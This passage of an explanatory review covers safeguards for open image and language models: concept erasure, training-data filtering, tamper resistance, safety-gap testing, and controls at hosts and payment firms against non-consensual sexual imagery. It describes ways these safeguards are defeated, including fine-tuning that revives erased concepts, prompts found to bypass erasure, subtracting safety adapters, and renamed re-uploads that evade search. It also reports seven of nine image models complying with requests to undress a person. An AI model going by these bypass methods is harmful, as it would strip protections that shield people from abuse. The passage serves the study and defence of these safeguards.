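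The table also shows that the checker blocked fewer pictures after fine-tuning, even where people found more unsafe ones, perhaps because it was worse at recognizing unsafe content in cartoons. If so, an adapter that only changes the style could make a checker less reliable.

He and colleagues applied LoRA only to the text encoder, whereas UCE had edited the cross-attention weights. The edit in the formula above depends on the embedding $c$. If the retrained encoder produces a different embedding $c'$ for the same word, the edit acts on it only in proportion to the overlap $c^\top c'$. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken an edit without changing any of the edited weights.

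### Dog photos and returning concepts

*Erased but Recoverable* contains the most systematic of these comparisons. Li and colleagues used seven methods to erase guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned each model in three ways, each for 200 steps on four photos of a dog. DreamBooth trains the model to associate a rare word with the dog, LoRA trains an adapter, and Custom Diffusion changes a small selection of weights. The figures below are the percentages of ordinary prompts that produced the erased concept. ResAlign and SHACE are designed to withstand fine-tuning.

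| Concept and method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 44 | 50 | 57 | 34 |
| Nudity, UCE | 28 | 54 | 53 | 58 |
| Nudity, ResAlign | 12 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Nudity, SHACE | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Gun, ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Gun, UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Gun, ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Gun, SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
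| Van Gogh, UCE | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Van Gogh, ResAlign | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Van Gogh, SHACE | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Fine-tuning on four dog photos doubled the rate of nudity after UCE and brought back guns in about a quarter of cases after ESD. Other results barely changed, and nudity after ESD became rarer with Custom Diffusion. How fragile erasure is therefore depends on the erasure method, the concept and the kind of fine-tuning.

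The nudity detector counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so 44% does not mean that nearly half of the pictures were sexual. The gun and Van Gogh figures are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 prompts. If there were 50, the rise from 2% to 8% for Van Gogh after ESD is a difference of three pictures.

Li and colleagues also searched for prompts that would get around the erasure. With one erasure method, which learns from pictures of the concept as well as its name, such prompts initially succeeded in producing nudity 12% of the time. After fine-tuning on the dog with either DreamBooth or LoRA, they succeeded 77% of the time. Erasure that withstands these prompts at release can therefore fail after a user fine-tunes the model on harmless images.

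### Building in resistance

ResAlign adds the effect of later fine-tuning to the erasure objective. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, choose the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

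Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model is good at producing harmful pictures, and $R$ measures how far its harmless output has moved from the original. The term in square brackets is the harmful ability that returns when simulated fine-tuning turns $\theta$ into $\theta_{\text{FT}}$.

Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of hundreds of training steps would take too much memory. So they treat fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new data but remain close to the starting point:

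$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

Repeated runs of the simulation vary the data, training methods and settings. The approximation suits ordinary users, who adjust a good model slightly, but someone determined to restore a concept has no reason to keep the weights close to $\theta$.

Li, Gu and colleagues designed ResAlign mainly to withstand harmless fine-tuning. They report that it also works when the fine-tuning data includes harmful pictures and when attackers adapt to the method. In the dog test, nudity rose by no more than two percentage points with ResAlign.

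SHACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Erased but Recoverable*, controls where the erasure goes. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each have their own part of the weight matrices. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects and recorded how much each head's output changed. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U$ are a head's $r$ main output directions before and after, their measure of stability is

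$$\text{Sim} = \frac{\lVert U_0^\top U \rVert_F^2}{r}$$

This is the earlier measure of overlap between adapters, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They also checked whether the strength of each head's output stayed the same.

Some heads hardly changed. Fine-tuning erased models also tended to leave the outputs of these stable heads closer to the original model's than those of other heads, so an erasure stored in a stable head is likely to fade. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and makes the change in the others.

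Freezing heads clearly helped. After DreamBooth, guns returned in 34% of pictures without freezing, compared with 6% with SHACE. The case for choosing the stable heads is weaker, because guns returned in only 4% of pictures when 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads were frozen instead. The choice mattered more against prompts designed to get around the erasure, which succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen, 42% with random heads and 38% with the least stable. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning.

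The main tests of SHACE all fine-tuned the model on harmless subjects (a dog, a person or a vase) for up to 600 steps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that change the weights, offers no general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the erased concept itself.

### Deliberate relearning

Hostile fine-tuning is the more important test for misuse. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 fine-tuning steps on harmful pictures largely restored a model's unsafe abilities. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ESD-erased model regained Van Gogh's style within 100 steps, and concludes that an attacker can train an ESD-erased model about as easily as an ordinary one.

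GIFT tries to make relearning itself difficult. It alternates between two kinds of training step. One uses ordinary pictures and the usual noise-prediction error, to keep the model useful. The other uses pictures of the unwanted concept and minimizes

$$-\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_m, c_m, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j \text{MSE}(z_j, n_j)$$

where $x_m$ is a noisy picture of the unwanted concept and $c_m$ its caption. The first part makes the network worse at predicting the noise in such pictures. The second pushes the output $z_j$ of each internal layer towards random noise $n_j$. Abdalla and colleagues include it because a model can fail to draw a concept while its inner layers still carry the information needed to do so, and later training could reconnect that information to the output.

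They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 20 pictures in Van Gogh's style. The model produced none of his style until about step 600. Later it began to copy the training pictures but still failed to apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. An adapter trained on the protected model also failed, whereas one trained on an ESD-erased model succeeded. IMMA, an earlier method of the same kind, blocked relearning at least as well but left the model much worse at learning harmless subjects.

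For sexual content, the researchers tested the model after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 training steps, and the protection still held at 2,500. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps", but the test ended there, so the protection may last longer. That is also a modest amount of training, since Kim and colleagues took 2,000 steps to teach FLUX.1 to draw Pokémon. The attacker also had only 20 pictures, compared with the 1,000 used for the adapter that undid the filtering of children in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues.

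GIFT has so far protected against one concept at a time, and the GIFT paper warns that better adaptation methods might defeat it. It is still the strongest of these three against the threat that matters most here, because its main tests used training data chosen to restore the concept. A developer could combine it with dataset filtering, which would leave an attacker no remaining ability to revive and no easy way to teach the model a new one. None of the experiments described here tried that combination.

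The results for ResAlign, SHACE and GIFT concern pictures that come straight from the fine-tuned generator, so they do not extend to a separate face swapper that takes such a picture as input. Like filtering, erasing a celebrity's name would not stop the swapper, however durable the erasure. Durably erasing sexual content would prevent the generator from supplying sexual pictures to the swapper, but the user could turn to another generator or start from an existing picture.

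### Erasure as an adapter

The one-dimensional adapter that Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023 puts the erasure in a file of its own. For an input $x$, the adapted layer computes

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\, v_{\text{sig}}$$

This is a rank-1 adapter, in which the row $v_{\text{reg}}$ detects the concept and the column $v_{\text{sig}}$ suppresses it. The researchers train it without changing $W$, using an objective much like ESD's plus a term that preserves the output for other concepts. The file can be as small as 0.05% of the model's size.

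Because the erasure is separate from $W$, it also works on other models derived from the same base. If someone has fine-tuned the base into $\widetilde{W}$, a program can add the same adapters to it without any training:

$$y = \widetilde{W}x + \sum_c \gamma_c\, (v_{\text{reg},c}^\top x)\, v_{\text{sig},c}$$

A company that hosts hundreds of variants could train one adapter to erase a newly forbidden concept and attach it to all of them. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this is more than 160 times as fast as repeating the erasure for each model.

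The strength $\gamma_c$ depends on the prompt, so that an adapter for Van Gogh doesn't affect a request for Picasso. The program compares the prompt's embedding with that of the concept's name, but this gives a score of only 0.46 for a prompt that describes a swirling night sky in the style of Van Gogh. The program therefore also calculates the share of the name's word fragments that appear in the prompt, and uses the higher of the two scores. This correction only helps when the prompt contains the name, so the safeguard might be weaker for a prompt that describes the style in other words.

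*Erased but Recoverable* reported weaker results for the adapter than its makers had. Before any fine-tuning, 42% of prompts for Van Gogh and 44% of those for nudity still produced the concept. After fine-tuning on the dog, the rates rose to 50% for Van Gogh and between 52% and 60% for nudity.

Even a perfect detachable safeguard file would protect only people who choose to use it, because anyone can run the original weights $W$ without loading the safeguard's change $S$. With ESD, $S$ is part of the released weights, so a user who has no copy of the original has to cancel it by training or with someone else's adapter. A school that runs its own image generator could still benefit from a detachable file, because it controls the computer and wants the safeguard in place.

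A developer could merge the adapter into the weights and release only the merged model, which would prevent users from leaving the adapter off. But if the developer had also published the adapter for use with other models, anyone could subtract it from the merged weights.

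## Whether the same holds for language models

When pictures of children were filtered out of an image generator's training data, a determined user needed at most about ten extra attempts to get around the filtering. Filtering a language model's training text has withstood much longer attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training, then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards for open language models had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

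### Filtering text on biological threats

The full filter had two stages. First, a program searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

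O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on all the text and the others on filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, 8–9% of all documents.

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless biology, to avoid testing for dangerous knowledge directly. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without the other options in the prompt, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

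The filtered models showed no clear loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Such broad tests can miss narrower damage. When an image filter made mothers look a decade older, the standard quality measure nearly missed the change. The researchers acknowledge that their filters may have had effects the benchmarks don't cover.

The filtered models resisted the hostile fine-tuning, which used 305 million tokens of biology text, far better than models with safeguards added after training. They also learned nothing about the filtered subject from fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful topics. Similarly, erased concepts returned in image models after training on photos of a dog. How thoroughly a method removes a concept seems to matter in image models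 too, since *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) found that a few pictures restored shallowly erased concepts more easily than deeply erased ones.

Ten thousand steps is still not much training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full run would cost about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

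### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Suppose a developer removes every document about hermit crabs from a language model's training data. If a user asks what size of shell a growing crab needs, the model can only guess. But if the user pastes a page from a pet-care guide above the question, the model can find the answer there.

This works because language models, like image generators, use attention layers. Let $Q$ hold the queries for the question, $K_q$ and $V_q$ the question's own keys and values, and $K_D$ and $V_D$ those of the pasted document. With one matrix stacked on the other, the layer computes

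$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K_q; K_D]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_q; V_D]$$

An ordinary language model can use information from a document in its prompt without any change to its weights. IP-Adapter similarly lets an image generator use a reference photo, but it needs extra trained layers. A search tool can find and insert the document automatically. Someone can also compile a collection of documents once and share it, as makers of adapters share their files. The developer tests the model's answer to a question alone, $f(q)$, while the user gets its answer to the question with the document $D$ added, $f(q, D)$.

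O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

*UnUnlearning* (2024) argued that even perfect removal of knowledge would not stop a model from using that knowledge if it were put back in the prompt. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that a model could use "forgotten" knowledge in this way. *UnUnlearning* also argued that developers would need to filter content while the model runs, but users can run an open-weight model without the filter.

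Retrieval may add less to the danger than a reference photo does. A photo of Ana doesn't show her as an astronaut, so the generator has to create that part of the image. If a document already contains the answer, the user could read it, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little. They also wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract would find them trivial. The test therefore shows that filtered models can look up a fact, but not that they can combine many papers or work out why an experiment failed, the tasks where an expert would help most.

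### Why expertise may be harder to restore

The two domains may differ because of the amount of material needed. A few hundred pictures can show a model what something looks like, but technical expertise consists of many separate facts, and a text about one may teach little about the others. The person doing the training also has to know which texts to collect. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

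O'Brien and colleagues tested language models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, the kind of content matters more than whether it is text or pictures. A visual category that a model can piece together from related pictures may have more in common with toxic text than with precise knowledge such as virology.

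Two other studies measured how much data it takes to restore what a filter removed, and their results differ widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to a billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the data for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The table compares these results with those for images.

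| What the filter removed | Model | Data used to restore it | How the researchers measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children (Creţu and colleagues) | Same design as the first Stable Diffusion | 1,000 pictures | People judged generated pictures |
| Medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion weights | About 100,000 tokens | Prediction of medical text |
| Virus proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion weights | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Prediction of virus proteins |
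| Text on biological threats (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens, the full attack | Multiple-choice questions |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which seems far too little to teach medicine, so the measure probably exaggerates the recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted training tokens until the filtered model could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. Only the filtered model had just trained on such papers, so part of its gain may have come from learning how the papers are written.

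The same study suggests that how much data an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on the subject. In a second version, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted the training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Although the subject was medicine in both versions, the largest model now needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The added steps caused little loss of general ability. Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

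How well filtering works also depends on how precise the filter is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a 30th of the computing power. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing a standard method of removing knowledge after training, compared with 13 times for the finer filter. The more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not carry over to other filters and tests.

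Restoring the models' ability with virus proteins did take a great deal of data, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the sequences are public, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which could be higher in other fields. O'Brien and colleagues consider this work a likely bottleneck. They used a ready-made collection of documents, part of a project that cost more than $200,000, including the tests. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the success of fine-tuning.

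It is also unclear whether capabilities will be harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more.

The image and text experiments also use different standards for success. Someone making pictures can generate a dozen and pick out the one that worked at a glance, but a novice who gets a dozen answers to a technical question may not know which is right. This could make a language model's expertise harder to misuse, even if the model relearned it as easily as an image generator relearns a type of picture.

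A better test would vary the breadth of the missing subject within each domain. Researchers could remove the rules of one invented board game from one language model's training data and all of organic chemistry from another's, then count the tokens needed to restore each. They could do the same with image generators, removing one cartoon character from one and a broad category such as vehicles from another. If breadth explains the difference, the board game should be as easy to restore as the Pokémon were, and restoring vehicles should take far more pictures.

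Even if collecting the data is expensive, only one person has to do it and share the result, as with adapters for image generators.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning by simulating attacks during training. Like ResAlign for image models, their method, TAR, judges the weights $\theta$ partly by what they become after an attack:

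$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low if the safeguard still works after a range of simulated attacks. The second is low if the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

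Later tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because two other teams had found it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model's writing worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open language models, including one with TAR, and tailored each attack to the model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model became much more willing to give harmful answers. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but before any attack it had already cut the general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18.

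Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. *TamperBench* did not test data filtering. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* came from its own researchers, who acknowledge that other attacks might work better.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer software that measures how much a model's safeguards hide. It tests how often the model answers dangerous questions, $c$, and how accurately it answers harmless questions on related subjects, $a$. The product $E = a \times c$ is a rough measure of how much useful help a malicious user could get. The software then removes the safeguards, repeats the tests and calculates the safety gap:

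$$E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}$$

In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after the safeguards were removed. If compliance rose from 5% to 95%, the gap (accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance) would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the training had taught the models to withhold knowledge they still had.

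A developer that tested only the released versions would miss this growth, because $E$ stayed below 0.05 for nearly all of them, whatever their size. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public reports from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek that they had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did run such tests on its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, it reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful use still fell short of its threshold for high capability. They argue that open models need this extra testing before release because malicious users can fine-tune a model and remove its protections.

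The measure's harmless questions may be easier than the dangerous ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, which would make $E$ too high. Guessing also raises the score, since a model that knew nothing but complied with 95% of requests would score $0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.24$.

The toolkit's usual attacks would also be too weak to test a filtered model, because they remove refusals but don't teach the missing subject. The model could look safe only because nobody had tried to restore what the filter removed. A fair test would include fine-tuning the model on that subject and giving it a search tool that can find documents about it. For an image generator, the developer would need to train an adapter on a harmless stand-in for the missing concept and attach an identity module.

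## Controls at model hosts, hosted services and payment firms

A developer can't take back an open model after releasing it, but people who misuse it still depend on other companies. Websites store the add-ons, online services run models for people without a suitable computer, and payment firms process the payments. Each is a possible control point, a place where an identifiable party can stop, change or remove something that misuse depends on.

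How useful a control point is depends on whether the party there sees the assembled system or a part that the system needs, whether it can act on what it sees, and how hard it is for users to go around it. In the example of the picture of Ana as an astronaut, a website that stores the face swapper has a file that works on any face and contains no information about Ana. If someone had trained an adapter on her instead, the site would have a file made to depict her, perhaps with her name on it. A service that runs the whole pipeline receives her photo, the prompt and the finished picture. The card company sees only that someone paid the service.

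| Party | What it sees | What it can do | How users can go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that stores files | Add-ons, with their names, descriptions and sample pictures | Delete or hide files, close accounts | Keep a copy or use another site |
| Service that runs models | Prompts, uploaded photos and finished pictures | Block requests or pictures, suspend users | Use another service or run a model at home |
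| Payment firm | The business and its payments | Stop handling the payments | Use free services or pay another way |

### Payment firms and Civitai's ban

Civitai sold memberships and Buzz, an on-site currency that people spent to generate pictures. It prohibited sexual pictures of real people but let users share adapters that could make them. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment firms, it banned self-harm content and several kinds of fetish content. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

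Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Later the same week, it banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited both the payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe. Both may have mattered, but the timing suggests the payment firms were the more urgent problem.

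Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. The figure comes from Wagner and Cetinic, who gave their data to the journalist who wrote 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. It is well above the roughly 34,000 that researchers counted around the end of 2024, perhaps because uploads continued or many models lacked the right label.

The payment firms did not have to tell one adapter from another, because Civitai could do that and depended on the firms. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the same pressure led a competitor, Tensor.Art, to restrict models of celebrities "temporarily". But Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic content whether or not it showed a real person, and Civitai's ban covered adapters of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. Payment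 firms are an effective control point, but they act against content they don't want to be associated with, which only partly overlaps with content that harms someone.

They also have little influence over volunteers who copy files for free. Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting their models, and users organized on the chat service Discord to save them. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website let visitors enter a model's old name, old address or file hash and get a link to the copy.

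### What a file hash can match

A hash is a number computed from a file's contents that can be used to identify the file. Civitai uses SHA-256, which produces a hash of 256 binary digits for a file of any size. Files with the same contents always have the same hash, and the chance that two given files with different contents share one is about 1 in $10^{77}$. Renaming an adapter does not change its hash, because the name is not part of the file's contents. Wagner and Cetinic's data included the hash of every deleted model. Hugging Face could have compared such a list with the hashes of its own files and found every exact copy, including renamed ones.

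Hashes match only exact copies. Changing one weight from 0.1250 to 0.1251 would make no visible difference to the pictures but would produce a completely different hash. A host could catch such near-copies by comparing the changes that two adapters make to the base model. If these are $\Delta_1 = B_1A_1$ and $\Delta_2 = B_2A_2$, a simple measure of similarity is

$$\frac{\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2 \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert \Delta_2 \rVert_F}$$

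where the top multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The measure is close to 1 for a slightly altered copy. The host has to compare the products, because someone could double every number in $B$ and halve every number in $A$ without changing what the adapter does.

Retraining also defeats this comparison, because a new adapter of the same person can have quite different weights if it is trained on other photos or from a different random start. To detect it, the host would have to generate test pictures and recognize the face.

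| Check | Renamed copy | Slightly altered copy | Newly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the person's name | Misses it | Finds it if the name is still there | Finds it if the maker used the name |
| List of hashes | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparison of weights | Finds it | Finds it | Probably misses it |
| Test pictures | Finds it if the host knows the face | Finds it if the host knows the face | Finds it if the host knows the face |

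Test pictures are the most general check, but they work best for celebrities. A host has no photo of Ana to compare with the test pictures unless she provides one, and she may not know the adapter exists.

### Hugging Face after the re-uploads

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still online, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI news site Transformer. One model that plainly broke the site's rules had been there for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, and the company removed some but not all of the models. It did not close the accounts that had uploaded most of them. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they knew of.

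About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had deleted some or all of the content from the accounts Transformer had asked about, but most of the accounts still seemed to exist. Another user was offering more than a dozen adapters explicitly meant for making sexual images of politicians and other public figures. The file names showed that the adapters were for a model used mainly for pornography. Hugging Face could have found them with a text search, without hashes or face recognition.

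Hosts sometimes have even clearer evidence of what people want an add-on for. Civitai lets users post "bounties", which are offers to pay someone to make something. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined all the public bounties posted over 14 months. Tools for steering models toward content they were not trained to generate dominated the market, and requests for sexual content grew to a majority. A fifth of the people who posted bounties made about half of the requests, so a host could affect much of the demand by acting on relatively few accounts.

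In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of models for abusive imagery. They found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai. Many of these words also have innocent uses, so the models would need to be checked to determine how many are abusive.

### Editing an adapter before others can download it

A host can also edit an adapter instead of deleting it. Suppose an actor wants to share an adapter of himself but doesn't want anyone to use it for fake soda advertisements. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that he name the unwanted concept when he uploads the file, and that the host edit the adapter before publishing it.

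The method resembles UCE, which rewrites the cross-attention layers of a base model, but it changes only the adapter. Let $\Delta$ be the original adapter's change to a layer $W$, and $\hat\Delta$ the edited one. With $c_t$ as the embedding of the unwanted concept, $c$ as that of a harmless one and $s$ as the adapter's strength, the host looks for the $\hat\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\lVert (W + s\hat\Delta)\,c_t - (W + s\Delta)\,c \rVert^2 + \eta\, \lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert_F^2$$

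The first term makes the layer treat "soda can" like, say, "glass of water", and the second keeps the rest of the adapter intact. A language model supplies five synonyms and five opposites to cover other wordings. The program also searches for small changes to the weights that would weaken the edit, and trains the edit to resist them. It then compresses the result back into two small matrices, so that the file works like any other adapter.

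If the first term reaches zero, then

$$s\hat\Delta c_t = W(c - c_t) + s\Delta c$$

The part with $W$ cancels the base model's response to the unwanted concept, so the edited file contains both the actor's likeness and a safeguard for the base model. A user can leave out the separate erasure adapters that Lyu and colleagues designed, but leaving out this file would also remove the likeness. Lowering the file's strength weakens both the likeness and the safeguard. In the tests, the safeguard held at strengths of 0.4 and above.

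An edit takes about 14 seconds on one data-centre graphics card and uses 0.23 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, one card could process all 221,304 adapters that Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai in about 36 days. The host can make the edit without the training pictures, but it needs to receive each adapter before the public does and know which base models it fits. It also needs to keep the original secret, because anyone who has the original can use it instead of the edited version.

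In tests of two art-style adapters on three base models, the method lowered a nudity detector's scores from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. These tests did not measure how well it keeps an adapter that depicts a real person from producing nudity. With adapters for a politician and a cat, Chen and colleagues tested the removal of blood instead, and the pictures' measured similarity to blood fell by less. They also tried to block nudity in pictures made with a celebrity adapter from Civitai, but they report only example pictures.

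They also combined an edited style adapter with five popular adapters, one at a time, to see whether these would bring nudity back. Four of the five made nudity much rarer even with the unedited adapter, so they were no threat to the safeguard. The fifth, a tool for changing people's clothes, raised the score from 0.63 to 0.70 for the unedited adapter and from 0.02 to 0.08 for the edited one. This is a good result, but it comes from only one relevant test, and nobody had designed that adapter to attack this safeguard.

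LoRAShield edits an adapter to block content that its maker lists as unwanted, so it mainly helps people who share adapters in good faith. Someone who makes an adapter for non-consensual intimate imagery won't list sexual content. A host could impose the edit on every adapter that depicts a person, but the maker would still have the original and could post it elsewhere. The method came too late for the models that Civitai deleted, because users already had the unedited files. It also doesn't protect a person from an identity module, which needs only a photo of them.

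### The audit of Hugging Face's Spaces

Hugging Face stores files and also runs programs. Its Spaces are small applications that users write and anyone can open in a browser. By July 2026 there were 1.5 million of them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examines the safeguards on Spaces, the models they use and what people ask them to do.

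To study the safeguards, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to review the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only about 15 of these (3%) had code that checked the finished picture, typically with Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photo.

They then gave each of nine models that power the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, plainly worded request to undress that person. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

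To learn what people ask for, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces did not advertise sexual content, and every user got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers used another AI model to sort the remaining 1,081 requests, which were in 33 languages. They found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% (about three in five of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photo. Women were the target in 95% of these cases, and 6.7% of the sexual requests concerned a minor.

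Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognizable. Civitai's ban mostly removed models of celebrities and lesser-known internet personalities, so it would have done little to protect most of the people in these photos. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the photos showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

The researchers consider 73% a minimum, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would attract more such requests. But the study's design may also have pushed the figure up. Every request failed, so a persistent user might have reworded the same request several times, and only exact repeats would count as duplicates. To protect privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or addresses, so they could not count users. The figure describes requests to a few new Spaces in one week and shouldn't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole.

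The other parts have limits too. A language model can misread code, and a Space might send pictures to an outside service whose filters don't appear in the Space's code. Nine models and one request are enough to show that such tools are easy to find, but not to estimate how common they are. The audit did not cover private or restricted-access Spaces.

The audit mostly shows that safeguards were missing, not that add-ons defeated them. It did not trace the seven models to their base models or establish whether any of those had a training-time safeguard. Missing safeguards look easier to fix than defeated ones, since a Space runs on Hugging Face's computers and the user could not disable a safety checker there.

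Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards among developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on this. It also said filtering prompts or scanning pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan quoted both statements from press reports in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked whether the company had tried either measure and what had prevented it. In France, the High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two national bodies (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

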